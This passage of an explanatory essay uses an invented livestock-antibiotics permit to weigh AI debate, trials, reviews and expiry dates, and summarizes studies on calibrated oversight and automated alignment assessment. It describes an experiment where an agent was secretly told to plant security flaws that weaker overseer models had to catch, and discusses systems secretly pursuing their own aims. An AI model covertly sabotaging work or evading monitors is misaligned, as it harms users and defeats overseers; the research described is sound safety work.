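
The ministry doesn't have to decide at the end of one exchange. In the original livestock debate, the officials stopped to call the laboratory, and that call settled the matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that the permit is worth 10 units but has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 200, and a test costing 2 units would reveal whether the loss will occur. Approving at once has an expected value of 10 − 0.1 × 200, or −10, and refusing is worth 0. Testing first and approving only if the test predicts no loss has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 2, or 7.

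Adjournment is the strongest available measure when the missing fact already exists. It doesn't help when the missing fact is how hospitals will prescribe in thirty years, because the ministry would have to wait thirty years to find out. An opponent could also ask for more research on any policy, so the officials could require the opponent to name a test, how long it would take, and which result would change their decision.

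If the decisive evidence will appear only later, the ministry could grant the permit and repeat the debate every few years with new data. The opponent would then have hospital records to point to instead of a forecast. A review can prevent the harm only if

d + w < h

where d is the time until the evidence appears, w the time it takes to withdraw the policy, and h the time until the harm becomes irreversible.

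Suppose 0.1 percent of farm bacteria are resistant at the start, the share doubles every three years, and the hospital drug is lost for good when it reaches 25 percent, which takes about 24 years. If the monitoring system can't detect the trend until the share reaches 5 percent, the warning comes after 17 years. If withdrawal takes ten years, the ministry finishes in year 27, three years too late. A system that detects the trend at 1 percent gives a warning after ten years, and the ministry finishes in year 20. The repeated debate is the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the monitoring. An opponent that loses the original debate could still help by saying what the ministry should measure.

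### Trials and staged adoption

A trial on 40 farms would quickly show whether the drugs raise yields. It might also show resistance building up on the farms themselves. A rare event is much harder to detect. Suppose a dangerous strain has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on any one farm in a given year. Over five years, it has only a 2 percent chance of appearing in a 40-farm trial. If the ministry then extends the permit to 20,000 farms, the strain has an 86 percent chance of appearing in the first year.

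The defender could truthfully tell the officials that a five-year trial had found no danger. The opponent's best reply would be that the trial had a 98 percent chance of finding none even if the danger was real. Officials can check that arithmetic more easily than a claim about bacteria.

Adding stages helps somewhat. A five-year trial on 400 farms would have an 18 percent chance of producing the strain, and one on 2,000 farms would have a 63 percent chance. The ministry would then have a good chance of learning about the danger while nine in ten farms were still not using the drugs. But bacteria spread, so even one appearance of the strain during a trial may do permanent damage. Staging works well for harms that stay where they start, such as a drug that makes animals ill, and for harms that grow slowly with the number of farms.

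### Expiry dates

The ministry could also issue a permit that lapses after ten years unless its defender wins a new debate. This would put the burden of proof back on the defender without requiring anyone to campaign for withdrawal. But farmers would adapt to the permit in the meantime by building larger sheds, breeding animals that do badly without the drugs, and borrowing against higher yields.

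Suppose each ten-year period of the policy brings a benefit of 10 units and an expected harm of 20. At the first debate, the coming period has an expected value of −10 and refusal has a value of 0, so the officials should refuse. If they approve the policy by mistake, withdrawing it after ten years might do 30 units of harm. Renewal would then have an expected value of −10 and withdrawal −30, so they should renew. An honest second debate on the same evidence about resistance could therefore correctly reach the opposite verdict. The original debate should include the harm of withdrawal, so that the opponent can argue that the expiry date is unlikely to end the policy.

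Reviews, trials and expiry dates can all fail together when harm appears only after farms have come to depend on the drugs. A narrower permit that bans every drug related to one used in hospitals doesn't depend on a timely warning, because it limits what the country can lose before anyone knows whether the danger is real.

### A caution setting that learns from mistakes

Refusal in the absence of strong evidence is the simplest conservative default, but a ministry that always used it would approve very little. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a way to adjust caution automatically over a long series of decisions. Each decision must include a fallback that does no harm, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score every option, and an option's penalty, Δ, is the total difference between their scores for it and their scores for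 the fallback. The system then chooses the option with the highest value of

U − λ × Δ

where U is the option's usefulness and λ is the level of caution. With invented scores, the livestock decision might look like this:

| Option | U | Δ | Score at λ = 0.25 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full permit | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 | −22 |
| Narrower permit | 7 | 2 | 6.5 | 5 | −1 |
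| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system grants the full permit at low caution, the narrower one at moderate caution, and neither at high caution. After each decision it observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates its caution:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the loss rate the user will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.3, a full loss raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless decision lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless decisions to offset one full loss.

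Overman and Bayati prove that after n decisions the average loss is at most

α + (C + D + 1) / n

where D is the longest delay, in decisions, before a loss becomes known, and C depends on how far the starting level of caution is from the level at which the system always chooses the fallback. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the situations.

Long delays make it useless for the ministry. Suppose C is 10 and the ministry makes one decision a month. With no delay, the second term falls to five percentage points after 220 decisions, or about 18 years. With a thirty-year delay, D is 360, and the same reduction takes 7,420 decisions, or about 618 years. The ministry could start at maximum caution, but it would refuse everything until the first results arrived thirty years later.

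Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort. About half the time, it was secretly instructed to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten overseers, all copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution after seeing four random files from the project. The fallback was the least thorough solution, which never had a planted flaw. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the expected result of ignoring the overseers and choosing the most thorough solution for a random share of problems and the fallback for the rest, at the same rate of flaws.

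| Target rate of flaws | Flawed solutions used | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of flaws close to the target. In another test, the share of sabotaged solutions jumped from 20 to 80 percent, and the rate stayed within about two percentage points of the target, while majority voting overshot it by much more. But the overseers' judgement added at most about one percentage point to the share of problems solved. Most of the safety came from using the agent's best work less often. The trade-off was better in a text-based adventure game, where a target of 15 percent cut ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent without reducing the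 agent's reward.

In the software test, the researchers planted the flaws, so the system got immediate feedback on whether it had chosen badly. The ministry would get no such feedback about resistance. The ministry also has no harmless fallback, since refusing the permit makes meat more expensive. Overman and Bayati say their method controls a long-run rate and is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

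### Whether approval makes officials less careful

Critics of debate research worry that it will reduce people's sense of risk more than it reduces the risk itself. Officials who have seen a permit survive a debate may skip the laboratory test, or consider policies they would once have thought too dangerous.

The size of this effect matters, and so does the quality of the debate. Suppose the officials' own review would catch half of all harmful recommendations, and also half of those that a debate lets through. By the earlier figures, a debate rejects 52 percent of harmful recommendations if the opponent's mistakes are unrelated to the defender's, but only 15 percent if the opponent is a copy of the model that made the mistake.

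| Debate | Share caught by officials' own review | Harmful policies approved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.0 |
| Unrelated opponent | 50% | 2.4 |
| Unrelated opponent | 0% | 4.8 |
| Copy of the defender | 50% | 4.3 |
| Copy of the defender | 40% | 5.1 |

With the unrelated opponent, debate leaves the ministry slightly better off even if the officials stop checking altogether. With a copy as the opponent, the benefit disappears if the officials check slightly less carefully. Bolder proposals can also cancel the benefit. If the officials stay just as careful but the number of harmful recommendations more than doubles, the ministry approves more harmful policies than it did without debate.

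Supporters reply that this objection would count against almost any safety measure. Engineers probably didn't spend much time worrying that seat belts would encourage reckless driving, and safety work in most fields has reduced harm anyway. The critics answer that car crashes happen every day, so designers and regulators soon find out if they have become overconfident, whereas a single AI failure may be unrecoverable. They add that research tends to fix the problems people already understand, which raises confidence without solving the rest.

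The supporters have the better argument about routine decisions, where the ministry would notice a rise in mistakes. For an irreversible permit, the critics' point about feedback is hard to answer. Neither side has measured how much less careful people become after an AI debate. The ministry could reduce the danger by committing to its other checks in advance, so that the laboratory tests every listed drug whoever wins the debate.

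### When every study is right and the conclusion is wrong

Three of the four people who wrote the debate safety case also helped write *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which considers a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make later AI systems safe. The plan ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't secretly pursuing its own aims. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work.

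The difficulty comes from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much to infer about the real world from a laboratory result. Agents trained on human approval will make mistakes on these tasks, and the mistakes that remain will be those that reviewers are least likely to notice. AI errors may also look different from human ones, so experienced reviewers may not know what to look for.

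In most sciences, later results correct earlier mistakes. Physicists once believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carried light, for example, but gave up the idea after experiments and a new theory contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this kind of correction, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone could correct the error.

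An assessment can also fail even when every study in it reports its measurements correctly. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the permit is harmful, and ten studies all find it safe. Each study has a 50 percent chance of missing the harm if the permit is harmful, and always finds the permit safe if it is harmless. If the studies are independent, the chance that the permit is harmful falls to about 1 in 9,000. Now suppose that all ten measured resistance only to farm drugs, and that there is a 20 percent chance that this choice would make them all miss the harm. The chance that the permit is harmful is then about 1 in 46, roughly 200 times higher.

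Bowkis and colleagues say that existing forms of debate don't handle this problem well. Debate breaks a claim into parts that together imply it, but an overall assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. An opponent that examined the ten studies one at a time would find nothing wrong. If it noticed that they all measured the same drugs, it could say so in a sentence, and the officials could check. But many shared assumptions are hard to see, and two debaters with the same training may make them too.

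They propose testing AI systems on sets of related events to see whether the systems combine dependent evidence correctly. They also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture as much of its information as possible, so that people have less to check and combine. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers the easier part of the problem, ten kinds of failure that researchers can measure with public benchmarks or automated tools. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, it acknowledges that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

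For the ministry, what the next study tests matters more than the number of studies. An eleventh study of farm drugs would leave the chance of harm at about 2.2 percent. If a study tested hospital drugs directly and found no harm, it would halve that chance to 1.1 percent, assuming the same 50 percent chance of missing the harm.
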